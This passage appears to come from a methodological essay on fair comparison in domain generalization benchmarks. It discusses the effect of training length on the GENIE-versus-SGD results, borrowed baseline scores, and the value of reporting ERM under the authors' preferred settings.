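GENIE leads SGD by 18.7 points after 5,000 steps and by 5.2 after 15,000. The standard 5,000 steps therefore favour methods that learn quickly. Most of the 18.7 points reflect speed rather than a lasting difference in accuracy, though speed may be what matters to a user with little computing power. In their main multi-source comparison, Cho and colleagues take SGD's OfficeHome score of 68.5% from another paper that they say followed the same protocol. GENIE beats that score by 1.2 points.

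Researchers sometimes also alter a method to fit their protocol. Zhang and colleagues left out the stage in which PSDG learns from test images, to make the comparison fair. That is reasonable in this setting, but the resulting score does not measure PSDG as originally designed.

Despite these objections, papers can still share a protocol if they don't rely on it alone. A paper can report its method under the common settings and again under the settings its authors prefer, with ERM trained under both. The ERM score under the preferred settings matters most, because it shows how much of the improvement comes from those settings alone. Getting that score usually takes little extra work, since ERM is the simplest method to train, yet Heidari and colleagues list nine earlier methods on PACS and no ERM score. A plot of accuracy against training steps would settle the question of training length,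 as long as nobody uses the target-domain curve to decide when to stop.
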